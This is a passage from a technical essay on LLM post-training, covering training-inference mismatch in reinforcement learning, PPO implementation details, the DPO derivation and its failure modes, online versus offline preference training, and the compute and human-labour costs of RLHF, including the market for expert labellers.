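*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) provides strong evidence against that view. It compares vLLM with VeXact, a generation program whose probabilities match the training program's exactly. Both runs applied REINFORCE to a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 64 H100 GPUs. With vLLM, the training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280. With VeXact, it kept rising and reached 0.753. The mismatch was the only difference between the runs, so it was enough to cause the collapse.

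Further experiments used GRPO on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. GRPO uses the probability the policy gave each token when generating it, which a developer can take from the generation program or recompute with the training program. Training failed either way. With recomputed probabilities, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and later dropped almost to zero. The usual measurements of KL divergence looked normal during the early decline. With the generation program's probabilities, the reward fell to about 0.4 and stayed there. The reward in the VeXact run stayed at around 0.93.

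VeXact removes the mismatch by using the same model code in both programs and adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. This is somewhat slower, because generation software normally uses the fastest order for the current batch.

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, propose a simpler fix, which is to replace BF16 with FP16. Both formats use 16 bits, but FP16 assigns 10 of them to the fractional part of a number and BF16 assigns 7, so FP16 is eight times as precise. FP16 covers a much narrower range, so very small gradients can round to zero. Training programs prevent this by multiplying the loss by a large factor and dividing the gradients by it afterwards. Pretraining benefits from BF16's wide range, but Qi and colleagues argue that by the time reinforcement learning starts, the model's values have settled and precision matters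 more. Switching to FP16 made training more stable across several algorithms and model families. The two formats gave similar benchmark scores before training, so the benefit probably comes from better agreement between the training and inference programs, not from a more capable starting model.

Other fixes leave the mismatch in place and correct for it. Yao and colleagues weight each token by its probability in the training program divided by its probability in the generation program, and cap the weight so that a few tokens cannot dominate the update. Several widely used training libraries have adopted this method, but it may not be enough on its own for long runs. In the VeXact study, the combination of corrections that best matched the mismatch-free run also discarded entire responses with a large accumulated mismatch. Discarding responses wastes some of the expensive generation work.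 Computing the weights can also require another forward pass, which Qi and colleagues estimate adds about 25% to the cost of training.

A fixed cap also treats tokens unevenly, as Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, explain. They write the weight as

weight = p + (1 − p) × D

where p is the token's probability in the training program and D is the ratio of the two programs' odds for it. Suppose D is 3. A token with p = 0.1 gets a weight of 2.8, while a token with p = 0.99 gets 1.02. A cap of 2 affects only the first, although the programs disagree equally about both. Their method caps D instead. On three models and five mathematics benchmarks, it had the highest average score of the corrections they tested for every model.

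All three were mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. The mismatch is worst in such models because a tiny numerical difference can change which experts the router picks, so that the two programs effectively run different networks. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) proposes recording the experts chosen during generation and reusing them in training.

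A drawback of this method, called routing replay, is that it trains a slightly different policy from the one used later, when the router selects the experts, as Zheng, Lin and colleagues note. In their experiments, which took hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours, plain policy gradients with weighted tokens were the most stable when each batch was used for one update. With several updates per batch, training needed both clipping and routing replay. Recorded routes also become outdated as the router learns, a problem that *PR2* (2026) tries to reduce by predicting routes.

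Researchers disagree about whether rounding is the root cause of the mismatch. *Beyond Precision* (2026) attributes its growth to noisy gradients and the way the model changes during training, and recommends lowering the learning rate when responses suddenly get longer. This stabilised training and gave better peak performance than the weighting correction. The two explanations are compatible, because the VeXact runs show that removing the numerical differences can prevent collapse, while the learning-rate results suggest that large, noisy updates make those differences grow.

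### Small details and unstable training

PPO is also sensitive to details that papers often leave out. While trying to reproduce OpenAI's early work on summarising Reddit posts, Huang and colleagues listed more than 20 details that mattered. Several involve ordinary data handling. For example, many programs use the same token to mark the end of a text and to fill unused space in a batch. Training ignores the filler, so it also ignores the end marker, and the model often doesn't learn to stop.

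The reward model outputs a number at every token, but only the number at the end marker is a meaningful score for the response. In one example, that number was 0.65, while the values at earlier tokens were as low as −7.04. If the program misidentifies the last token, it can therefore give a good response a very low score without crashing.

Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, creates a problem similar to the training-generation mismatch. If it stays on, the policy gives the same token a different probability each time, so PPO's probability ratios differ from 1 before any update. Huang and colleagues switched it off at every stage. With these details in place, they used one learning rate for all stages and model sizes, and their 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models beat OpenAI's published 1.3-billion-parameter model. This suggests that some of PPO's reputation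 for needing extensive tuning comes from unnoticed implementation errors, though training a model to summarise short posts is easier than training a general assistant.

Other precautions protect the policy from the critic's errors early in training. *OpenRLHF* (2024), which describes an open-source training library, lists several: starting the critic from the reward model (as InstructGPT did), giving it a higher learning rate than the policy, and freezing the policy at first while the critic learns.

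In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) found that limiting how far the policy can move matters most for making PPO work. They also found that response length, perplexity (a measure of how uncertain the model is about its text) and KL divergence from the fine-tuned model revealed instability better than the reward or the loss. The VeXact results complicate this finding, because KL divergence between successive policies can look normal while the mismatch is already causing harm.

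In the equal-sized example, dropping the critic, as GRPO does, reduces the arithmetic from 20N to 12N per token and the memory from 2.52 to 1.40 terabytes. Zheng, Lin and colleagues excluded critics from their study because they had found it "inherently difficult (if not impossible)" to obtain reliable ones at scale. But GRPO loses its advantage in arithmetic if it needs more than 1.67 times as many rollout tokens as PPO, and it probably loses its advantage in time at a lower ratio, because generation is the slow part. Dropping the critic also doesn't remove the generation bottleneck or the mismatch.

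Choosing prompts better can reduce the number of rollouts. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models with Intrinsic Exploration*, Sun, Guo and colleagues (2025) started with prompts whose wording the model predicted well, moved gradually to less predictable ones, and gave more weight to uncertain responses. A 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model trained this way needed 1.1 million rollouts instead of 3 million to reach a similar average score. As in the last row of the memory table, they trained only the policy and used no KL penalty.

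### Overhead from human judgement

Most of this machinery would still be necessary without human judgments of responses. Sheng and colleagues note that a verifiable reward can replace the reward model while the rest of their system remains. In the PPO example with equal-sized models, removing the reward model saves 0.14 of 2.52 terabytes of memory and 2N of 20N operations.

The reference model is partly a requirement of human feedback and partly one of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can run without it, and the KL penalty it is used for is more useful when the reward is learned. If both frozen models, the reward model and the reference model, are attributed to human feedback, then human feedback accounts for 11% of the memory and 20% of the arithmetic, and reinforcement learning accounts for the rest.

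Human feedback takes a larger share of the arithmetic when the reward model is bigger than the policy. When GRPO trains a seven-billion-parameter policy with a reference model of the same size and a 70-billion-parameter reward model, scoring accounts for two thirds of the total. Some newer reward models also generate written reasoning before giving a score, which adds a second slow generation stage. Verifiable rewards need machinery of their own, such as isolated environments for running the policy's code safely.

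Training the reward model takes comparatively little compute. Huang and colleagues made one pass over 92,858 comparisons. Even if every prompt and response together reached the maximum length of 638 tokens, that pass would cover about 120 million tokens, while pretraining uses trillions.

Coordinating people with machines is the larger burden. If judging each response took a person one minute, a batch of 1,024 would take 17 hours of work before the policy could update once. The reward model removes this wait from individual steps, but for each new labelling round the developer must sample fresh responses, send them to labellers, check the answers, retrain the reward model and restart reinforcement learning. Anthropic's weekly rounds, for example, tied the pace of improvement to human work that more GPUs could not speed up.

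## Training on comparisons without reinforcement learning

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on a fixed set of comparisons, without most of this machinery. Rafailov and colleagues derived it from the same objective as classic RLHF and reported that it matched or beat PPO on summarisation and dialogue with models of up to six billion parameters.

### From the reward to the DPO loss

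The derivation starts from q, the policy that maximises the reward minus the KL penalty. Solving the formula for q for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(q(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Z is impractical to compute, but the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term β log Z(x) cancels. This leaves (omitting the prompt)

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β log(q(A)/π₀(A)) − β log(q(B)/π₀(B)))

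Language models can compute every probability on the right. DPO puts the trainable policy π in place of q and uses the usual reward-model loss, with β log(π/π₀) as an implicit reward:

loss = − log σ(β log(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)))

The gradient is

−β σ(−gap) × (∇log π(chosen) − ∇log π(rejected))

where the gap is the difference between the two implicit rewards. Each step amounts to supervised training on the chosen response and the reverse on the rejected one. The weight σ(−gap) shrinks once the policy ranks the pair correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the model degenerate.

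In the earlier example of three responses with β = 1, suppose a labeller prefers C to A. Before training, the policy equals the reference model, so the gap is 0 and the weight is 0.5. If each response has its own logit, a step of size 1 raises C's logit by 0.5, lowers A's by 0.5 and leaves B's unchanged.

| Response | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| A (rejected) | 0.70 | 0.54 |
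| B (not compared) | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| C (chosen) | 0.10 | 0.21 |

The gap is now 1, so the predicted chance that people prefer C has risen from 50% to 73%. The next step on this pair would have a weight of only 0.27. B also became more likely, although nobody judged it, because the probabilities have to add up to 1.

### What remains to compute

DPO takes about 8N operations per token, 6N to update the policy and 2N to run the reference model, compared with 20N in the PPO example. Because the responses and the reference model are fixed, a program can calculate the reference probabilities in advance and store one number per response, which takes about half a megabyte for 61,000 comparisons. Training a 70-billion-parameter policy then takes 1.12 terabytes of memory for the model and optimiser, the same as pretraining. DPO also avoids any mismatch between the probabilities from the generation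 and training programs, because it doesn't need a generation program.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared the training times of the two methods, using a 13-billion-parameter policy and about 61,000 comparisons. DPO took 9 hours. PPO took three days, plus about 10 hours for the reward model, so it took about nine times as long in total. This ratio is approximate because the training clusters had either 128 or 256 chips. Rollouts took more than 95% of PPO's training time.

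Learning from human preferences can therefore be almost as simple to engineer as supervised fine-tuning. However, DPO does not reduce the human work of making the comparisons.

### Probability in the wrong places

The DPO loss depends on how the chosen response's probability changes relative to the rejected one's. Doubling the chosen response's probability and cutting the rejected one's to a fifth gives the same loss as halving the first and cutting the second to a twentieth. Because a network uses the same parameters for many responses, lowering the probability of a rejected response can also lower that of a similar chosen one.

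*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this effect likelihood displacement. It distinguishes benign cases, where the probability moves to equally good responses, from catastrophic ones, where it moves to much worse responses, such as ones with the opposite meaning. Catastrophic cases occurred even in training on a single prompt with one-token responses. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports large falls in the probability of both chosen and rejected responses on test data, so the effect isn't limited to the training examples.

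Probability can also move to responses that are absent from the data. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the reference model assigns 0.5 to each of two responses and 0 to a third. The only comparison prefers the first response to the second. A policy with probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 minimises the DPO loss, although it mostly produces a response that the reference model would never give. The loss does not penalise this because it compares the policy with the reference model only on responses in the dataset. Under PPO, the policy would generate the third response during training and incur an infinite KL penalty.

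The same weakness may explain some of their results with a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. When the model was first fine-tuned on a different dataset from the one containing the comparisons, it gave safe responses 55.4% of the time after DPO and 99.5% after PPO. Fine-tuning it first on safe responses from the comparison dataset raised the DPO figure to 71.8%.

On a set of competitive programming problems, PPO raised a 34-billion-parameter model's pass rate from 15.2% to 22.4%, while DPO lowered it to zero. This looks more like a failed training run than a general limit of DPO. The DPO-trained model wrote meaningless code, and its training comparisons used existing correct and incorrect programs instead of programs it had written. PPO also did badly in a basic version with small batches, which lowered the pass rate on easy problems from another coding benchmark from 38.6% to 18.0%.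 With larger batches and two other changes, PPO reached 44.4%.

### Fixed and fresh responses

Offline methods such as DPO train on a fixed set of responses, while online methods keep generating new ones from the current policy. Ivison and colleagues compared DPO with PPO on the same starting model and labelled data, using five preference datasets and 11 benchmarks. PPO's average score was 0.7 points higher than DPO's. It scored 2.9 points higher in coding and 2.3 higher in safety, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. The choice of data had a much larger effect, with DPO's average ranging from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets.

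PPO's advantage also depended on slow, fully online generation. With prompt batches eight times as large, training took 12 hours instead of 60, but the average score fell from 61.7 to 61.1, close to DPO's 61.0 on that dataset. Another PPO run with the original settings had scored 62.2, so differences of half a point may be noise.

PPO and DPO differ in both their loss and their data. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of the data in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* by using the same DPO-like loss on either fixed responses (offline) or fresh ones (online). Their policies had 770 million parameters, and an 11-billion-parameter model replaced the human judges. Online training reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets. It also generally had a higher win rate at the same KL divergence from the starting model.

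They then saved every response from the online run, with its label, and trained offline on the same data in random order. This barely improved on ordinary offline training, except on one dataset. Using high-quality responses from the finished online policy did not help much either. Shuffling the data only slightly did no harm. The compared responses apparently need to be ones the policy is likely to give at that point in training, though they need not come from the latest version.

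These experiments are from 2024 and used models that are now old. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied the same question on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by varying how often they updated the copy of the policy that generates responses with the latest parameters. A program checked the answers to mathematics problems, and a reward model scored responses to ordinary chatbot requests.

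| Method | When the generating copy is updated | Mathematics accuracy (Math500) | Chat win rate (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | Only before training | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 10 training steps | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| Online DPO | Every step | 58–59% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | Every step | 58–59% | 75.2% |

In mathematics, updating the copy only every 100 steps still gave 58.9%. The standard errors were over a point, so the online and semi-online methods were effectively tied. In chat, GRPO scored higher than online DPO on a second benchmark with a different judge, so it is hard to call either one better. The large difference is between stale and fresh responses. Since the responses can be 100 steps old, a developer can generate them in big parallel batches and avoid much of the waiting in fully online training.

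Model size also affects whether generating fresh responses is worth the cost. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026), online reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems did slightly worse than the best offline methods at 0.5 billion parameters and cost 46 times as much. At 1.5 billion parameters it scored highest, at 58.0%, compared with 54.4% for supervised fine-tuning and about 50% for DPO. The larger model produced enough correct solutions to learn from. The problems had checkable answers, so the result may not carry over to human preferences.

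Changing the DPO loss helped less. None of 20 variants significantly beat plain DPO at 1.5 billion parameters. SimPO, which drops the reference model, did significantly worse than DPO at that size but was the most accurate offline method at 7 billion. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that better offline losses might close the gap with online training in some settings, since some explanations of DPO's weakness don't apply to those losses.

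### When judging is simpler than writing

The benefit of online training is puzzling when a reward model provides the new labels. That model learned from the same comparisons that DPO uses, so its labels contain no extra information about people. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that online training with a reward model and DPO produce the same policy under ideal conditions, mainly that training finds the exact optimum and that the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions.

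Their explanation for the difference in practice is that a good reward model can be simpler than a good policy. A reward model scores a finished summary. A policy has to choose the first word before the rest exists, so its probability for that word must reflect the quality of all the summaries that could follow. DPO has to learn this more complicated function directly from the comparisons. The two-stage method first learns a simple reward model, then considers only policies that are optimal for some simple reward model. Having fewer candidates makes it easier to choose correctly with limited data.

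Swamy and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, using DPO's loss for both online and offline training. In the online version, the policy generated 25 summaries per post, a reward model ranked them, and the best and worst formed a training pair. This beat offline DPO by about 10 to 12 percentage points in win rate across several sizes of preference dataset. It also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, without new human labels. Nearly tripling the number of prompts hardly helped, so the advantage did not come simply from more samples.

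Two results support the idea that judging summaries is comparatively simple. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as larger reward models did. Separate reward models predicted held-out preferences more accurately than the implicit rewards of same-sized DPO policies.

The theory also predicts that online training stops helping when judging is as hard as writing. With two-word summaries, which leave little to plan after the first word, the gain from online training shrank to about 1 point. The gain disappeared when the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. Judging is as hard as writing in that case, because an accurate judge would have to know the reference summary and could then copy it.

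The results of both tests have other possible explanations. Two-word summaries leave less room for fresh samples to differ from old ones. A reward model that never sees the reference summary may also predict ROUGE-L poorly, and online training against a poor judge wouldn't help, however hard the summaries are to write. The shuffling experiment by Tang and colleagues is also a problem for the theory. The shuffled data contained all of the preference model's labels, so a policy trained on them should have had much of the benefit of the simple judge, but it usually did not. The theory probably explains part of the advantage, and the timing of the data another part.

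Judging is not always easier than writing. *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that models could verify facts better than they could produce them, but only within a certain range of exposure to those facts in training. It also discusses an earlier study in which models were better at generating than at verifying on other kinds of task. The case for reinforcement learning on this ground therefore depends on the task. Swamy and colleagues expect the advantage to grow in tasks that need long-range planning, such as multi-turn conversations and work by AI agents, but they didn't test this.

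### Repeated rounds and current recipes

Developers can replace stale data by repeating DPO on new responses. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the fully online version. At each step, the policy writes several responses to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the DPO loss compares the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. This brings back the reward model and the slow generation stage, but not the critic. With four responses per prompt and models of equal size, generating and scoring take as much arithmetic as the DPO update, so the total doubles. The program also can't compute reference probabilities in advance, because the responses don't exist yet.

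At that point DPO differs little from reinforcement learning. Suppose GRPO samples two responses with rewards of 1 and 0. Their advantages are +1 and −1, so the update raises the better response's log-probability and lowers the worse one's, as DPO does. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (2026) cites work showing that two-response GRPO is equivalent to online DPO.

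People can also judge the new responses, as in the online RLHF that Chen and colleagues study. This removes the need for a reward model, but training must again wait for labellers. In the safety experiments by Xu and colleagues, which used a reward model instead of labellers, four rounds of DPO raised the rate of safe responses to 99.9%, but the helpfulness score was −2.96, compared with at least 1.69 for PPO.

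Published open recipes tend to use DPO and reinforcement learning for different purposes. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes a version of the Tülu 3 recipe that starts with supervised fine-tuning, then applies DPO to preference pairs, and then uses reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and on instructions that a program can check. *WildTrace* (2026) likewise describes supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning as the three typical parts of current recipes.

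Some developers combine offline and online DPO. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which documents a family of open models with up to 70 billion parameters, reports tests of offline DPO, online DPO and several combinations of the two. It also reports tests of a length-normalised loss, which divides each response's log-probability ratio by its number of tokens so that long responses don't dominate.

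## What the computing and the labour cost

RLHF adds computing and labour costs to the cost of pretraining, and DPO reduces only the computing cost. In 2022 that added computing cost was small. Developers now use far more computing after pretraining, but mostly for training that needs no human judgement of individual responses. Spending on labour has also grown, and part of it now pays experts to write tasks and marking criteria instead of comparing answers.

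### Computing before and after pretraining

Researchers often measure large training runs in petaflop/s-days, each the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day. GPT-3's pretraining took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. For the largest InstructGPT model, Ouyang and colleagues used 4.9 for supervised fine-tuning and 60 for reinforcement learning, a total of 1.8% of the pretraining figure. They saved a lot of computing by pairing the 175-billion-parameter policy with a reward model and a critic of 6 billion parameters each.

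If an H800, the Nvidia chip that DeepSeek uses, rents for $2 an hour and runs at 30% of its top speed, GPT-3's pretraining would cost about $590,000. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning would cost about $10,000, or perhaps $30,000 because generation uses chips less efficiently. If a labeller took ten minutes to rank the responses to one prompt and earned $20 an hour, the 33,000 rankings would take 5,500 hours and cost $110,000. The labeller's time and wage are guesses, and computing cost much more when OpenAI did the work. Still, labour probably cost more than the computing for reinforcement learning, and neither cost much compared with pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues put the cost of their data collection and training, including experiments, at a fraction of what GPT-3 had cost.

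The most useful later figures are in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which lists 2,664,000 GPU-hours for pretraining, 119,000 for extending the length of text that the model can handle, and 5,000 for everything afterwards. The last figure is only 0.2% of pretraining, but it leaves out the hours spent training DeepSeek's R1 models. Those models contributed a lot to V3, because DeepSeek gave it some of its reasoning ability by distillation, which means training one model to imitate another.

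The 147,000 hours that Lambert cites for DeepSeek-R1 also cover more than one model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) attributes 101,000 of them to R1-Zero, an experimental model that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Creating fine-tuning data took 5,000 hours and training R1 itself took 41,000. At $2 an hour, the total is $294,000.

By December 2025, the budget for post-training, meaning all the training after pretraining, had grown again. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports a post-training budget of more than 10% of the pretraining cost. It also cites too little post-training as one reason open models trailed closed ones on hard tasks. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, says in *Introducing Composer 1.5* that post-training this coding model took more computing than pretraining its base model.

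| Model | Computing after pretraining, as a share of pretraining |
|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.5%, or about 5% with R1-Zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Over 10% |
| Composer 1.5 | Over 100% |

Cursor started from the same base model as for Composer 1 and scaled reinforcement learning 20 times further. If nearly all of the post-training was reinforcement learning, Composer 1 had already used at least 5% as much compute as pretraining. Cursor gave no absolute figures. Post-training compute can exceed pretraining compute more easily when the base model is small or lightly pretrained, so Cursor's reinforcement learning wasn't necessarily larger than anyone else's.

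Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that most language models used to get about 100 times as much computing in pretraining as in post-training. That changed around September 2024 with the techniques behind reasoning models. In its example, these techniques would allow a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training to match the performance of an earlier model that cost $200 million to pretrain and the same $2 million to post-train.

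These numbers are rough, but they explain why developers expanded the cheaper stage first. Tripling a $2 million stage costs an extra $4 million, while tripling a $200 million stage costs an extra $400 million. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training computing is growing tenfold every four months. At that pace, a stage that begins at 1% of pretraining would match pretraining after eight months, and further growth would require a much larger total budget.

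Most of this growth is in training that uses automated rewards. In *DeepSeek-V3.2*, rewards for reasoning and agent tasks come from rule-based checks of the outcome. DeepSeek generated over 1,800 practice environments and 85,000 prompts for the agent tasks. A learned reward model scores only general requests, using separate criteria for each prompt. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a similar division, with reward models built around the success criteria of each field.

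Training on human comparisons could hardly make use of that much computing, because a policy can learn only a limited amount from a fixed set of labels, however many rollouts it generates. The shares above 10% are therefore poor evidence of how much computing it takes to learn from human preferences. InstructGPT's 1.8% is a better guide, though it is old.

### Experiments and discarded runs

All the shares in the table cover only final training runs, but developers spend most of their research computing on other things. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took 9.6% of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024. They also found that final runs took 22.6% of $141 million at MiniMax and 12.3% of $216 million at Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending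 when they went public. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released.

MiniMax's share is uncertain because it depends on a video model whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Leaving out the company's video models lowers the share to about 12%, which Denain and Wu regard as a lower bound. They also warn that experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs, so the shares would differ if measured in arithmetic operations instead of dollars.

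None of this shows how much of the experimenting is on reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning probably makes up a larger share of experiments than of final runs, because it has many settings and collapses easily. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI chose not to post-train a model as large as GPT-4.5 on the same scale partly because this would have needed more experiments than the company had time or computing for. DeepSeek first tried its R1 methods on a 30-billion-parameter model, and its 147,000 hours don't include those trials.

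### How labellers produce comparisons

Collecting human feedback requires someone to write detailed guidelines, in addition to the time labellers spend comparing responses. OpenAI's final guidelines for InstructGPT asked for responses that were helpful, truthful and harmless, and told labellers, for example, that a response should not assume "football" means American football. The rules for conflicts between these aims changed during the project, from putting helpfulness first when labelling training data to putting truthfulness and harmlessness first when evaluating the finished models. The reward model therefore learned from somewhat different priorities than those OpenAI used to judge the finished models.

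To choose labellers, Ouyang and colleagues compared candidates' judgements with their own in ranking responses and flagging sensitive text. They usually required 75% agreement. Candidates also wrote responses to delicate prompts, and these responses needed an average score of about 6 out of 7. Finally, candidates named the cultural groups and topics for which they felt able to recognise offensive speech.

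The labelling program then showed one response at a time. Labellers rated its overall quality from 1 to 7 and answered up to 11 yes-or-no questions, such as whether it gave harmful advice or ignored the instruction. After rating the responses individually, they ranked all the responses to the prompt. OpenAI encouraged ties between responses of similar quality but dropped the ties when training the reward model.

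Other developers ask labellers how strongly they prefer a response. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale that forces a choice. Anthropic used an eight-point scale in 2022, then reduced each answer to "A" or "B" for training. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), Anthropic also left out every comparison in which the labeller expressed only the weakest preference. Meta used a seven-point scale for image tasks in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) and invited labellers to correct mistakes in the response they preferred. It kept the corrections optional because they improved quality but reduced the volume of data.

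InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another 73% of the time, a little less than halfway from the 50% expected by chance to full agreement. A second group, whom OpenAI hired without the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time, so the test did not obviously make labellers more consistent, though it may have made them more alert to sensitive content. Expertise didn't help much either, since researchers on an earlier OpenAI summarisation project had agreed with one another about 73% of the time. *TaP* (2025), a study of automatically generated preference data, found almost 80% agreement between people on 300 samples, compared with a more usual 60% to 75%. Agreement depends on how different the two responses are, so a higher rate doesn't necessarily mean better labellers.

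Several labels per comparison would reduce the noise, but Ouyang and colleagues mostly paid for one, which gives more information for the same money. Suppose each labeller makes a mistake 16% of the time, the rate worked out earlier from InstructGPT's agreement figures. Three labels on one pair then provide about 0.7 bits of information, while one label on each of three pairs provides about 1.1 bits. But single labels can't show which prompts people disagree about. The reward model learns something like an average preference, even where one group has much more at stake than another.

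With only about 40 labellers, the reward model might also have learned the tastes of a few individuals. Ouyang and colleagues tested this by dividing the labellers into five groups, training reward models on the choices of four groups and using them to predict the choices of the fifth. The predictions were right 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% when the models predicted the choices of labellers in the training groups. The drop is small, but all five groups had come through the same hiring process.

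InstructGPT's 33,000 rankings contain between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, depending on how many responses each ranking had. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches. As the model improved, labellers rated more pairs as nearly equal and expressed fewer strong preferences. Close pairs can be very informative under the Bradley-Terry model, but only if the choices reflect real differences and not guesswork. A developer that discards near-ties, as Anthropic did, has to pay for more comparisons to get the same number of usable ones, so human feedback can get more expensive as the model improves.

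Many developers buy comparisons from specialised suppliers. Lambert describes a small contract of about $500,000 with weekly deliveries over six weeks. The buyer can expect to throw out more of the early batches, while the two sides are still refining the instructions, and hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. Suppliers schedule mathematics and coding work weeks in advance, so a developer whose model is late can't always postpone the labelling. Labellers then compare responses from a model that the developer has little confidence in, a problem that doesn't arise with pretraining text. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on comparisons that never contributed to a final model.

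Users can provide comparisons for free, for example when a chatbot shows two answers and asks which is better. A company can train and monitor its own labellers, but it has little control over whether users read both answers. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes showing each user responses from a stronger and a weaker model. Attentive users should pick the stronger model's response more often, while careless users should choose about evenly, so a developer can estimate each person's attentiveness and filter the data. The filter may also remove careful users whose tastes differ from the majority's.

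### The market for expert labour

Hourly pay varies widely. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) cites 2023 estimates of $1 to $50 an hour for annotation of all kinds. In October 2026, Bloomberg reported that recruiters were advertising up to $400 an hour for attorneys, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays those figures, adds that experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work.

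Mercor, a San Francisco company founded in 2023, recruits such specialists for AI developers. Its gross revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to financial documents cited in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91% of that revenue came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most AI products. Mercor has told potential investors that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among its top customers. It plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 and hopes to work for Chinese developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

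Sacra, a firm that researches private companies for investors, estimates that Mercor's annualised gross revenue was $2 billion in June 2026 and $3 billion at the end of October. Annualised revenue projects the current pace over a whole year, so for a company growing this fast it is far more than customers have actually paid.

Gross revenue also includes the money Mercor pays its contractors. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article from August, reports that the company pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. Sacra's June estimate works out to about $5.5 million a day from customers, and the figure was probably nearer $6 million by August. Contractors would then receive roughly two thirds to three quarters of what customers pay.

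Divided equally among the contractors, $4 million a day comes to $133 each, which someone paid $400 an hour would earn in 20 minutes. Most contractors must therefore work short hours, earn far less than the advertised rates, or both.

Many of these people no longer compare answers. Lambert says that, besides preferences, human data today focuses mainly on prompts and very difficult tasks. Experts also write rubrics, lists of criteria that a judge model uses to mark responses. In a rubric for a question about ending a lease, a lawyer might require the right notice period and a warning about a common exception, and deduct marks for invented court cases.

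Rubrics are attractive because they can be reused. Suppose a lawyer paid $400 an hour can compare ten pairs of answers in an hour. The developer gets ten labels at $40 each, and they apply directly only to those 20 answers. If the lawyer spends the hour writing one rubric instead, a judge model can use it to grade every answer the policy gives to that question. The human work then grows with the number of prompts rather than the number of responses. Mercor's revenue is a poor measure of spending on RLHF because it can include rubrics, demonstrations and tasks with checkable answers as well as comparisons.

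The work is insecure. Mercor's contractors are gig workers, and The Star's headline refers to the prospect that they are training systems to do their own jobs. InstructGPT's labellers seemed content in a survey, but it is weak evidence about conditions in an industry that now employs tens of thousands of people through intermediaries. Of the 19 who answered, 17 agreed that the pay was fair and none called the instructions unclear. The survey was voluntary, fewer than half of the labellers answered it, and they were working closely with the researchers.

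### Comparing human data with computing

Zhu and Kang argue in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that human data already costs more than computing. They found that the combined estimated 2024 revenue of major labelling companies was about 3.1 times the combined computing cost of the final training runs for top models released that year. The companies included Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and LabelBox, and the models included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Large, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 2.

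The labelling total is much broader than the computing total. A labelling company's revenue covers everything its customers bought, including data for experiments, for unreleased models and for developers whose models are not on the list. The computing total covers only a handful of successful final runs. Zhu and Kang acknowledge in their notes that they excluded research computing and the cost of building data centres.

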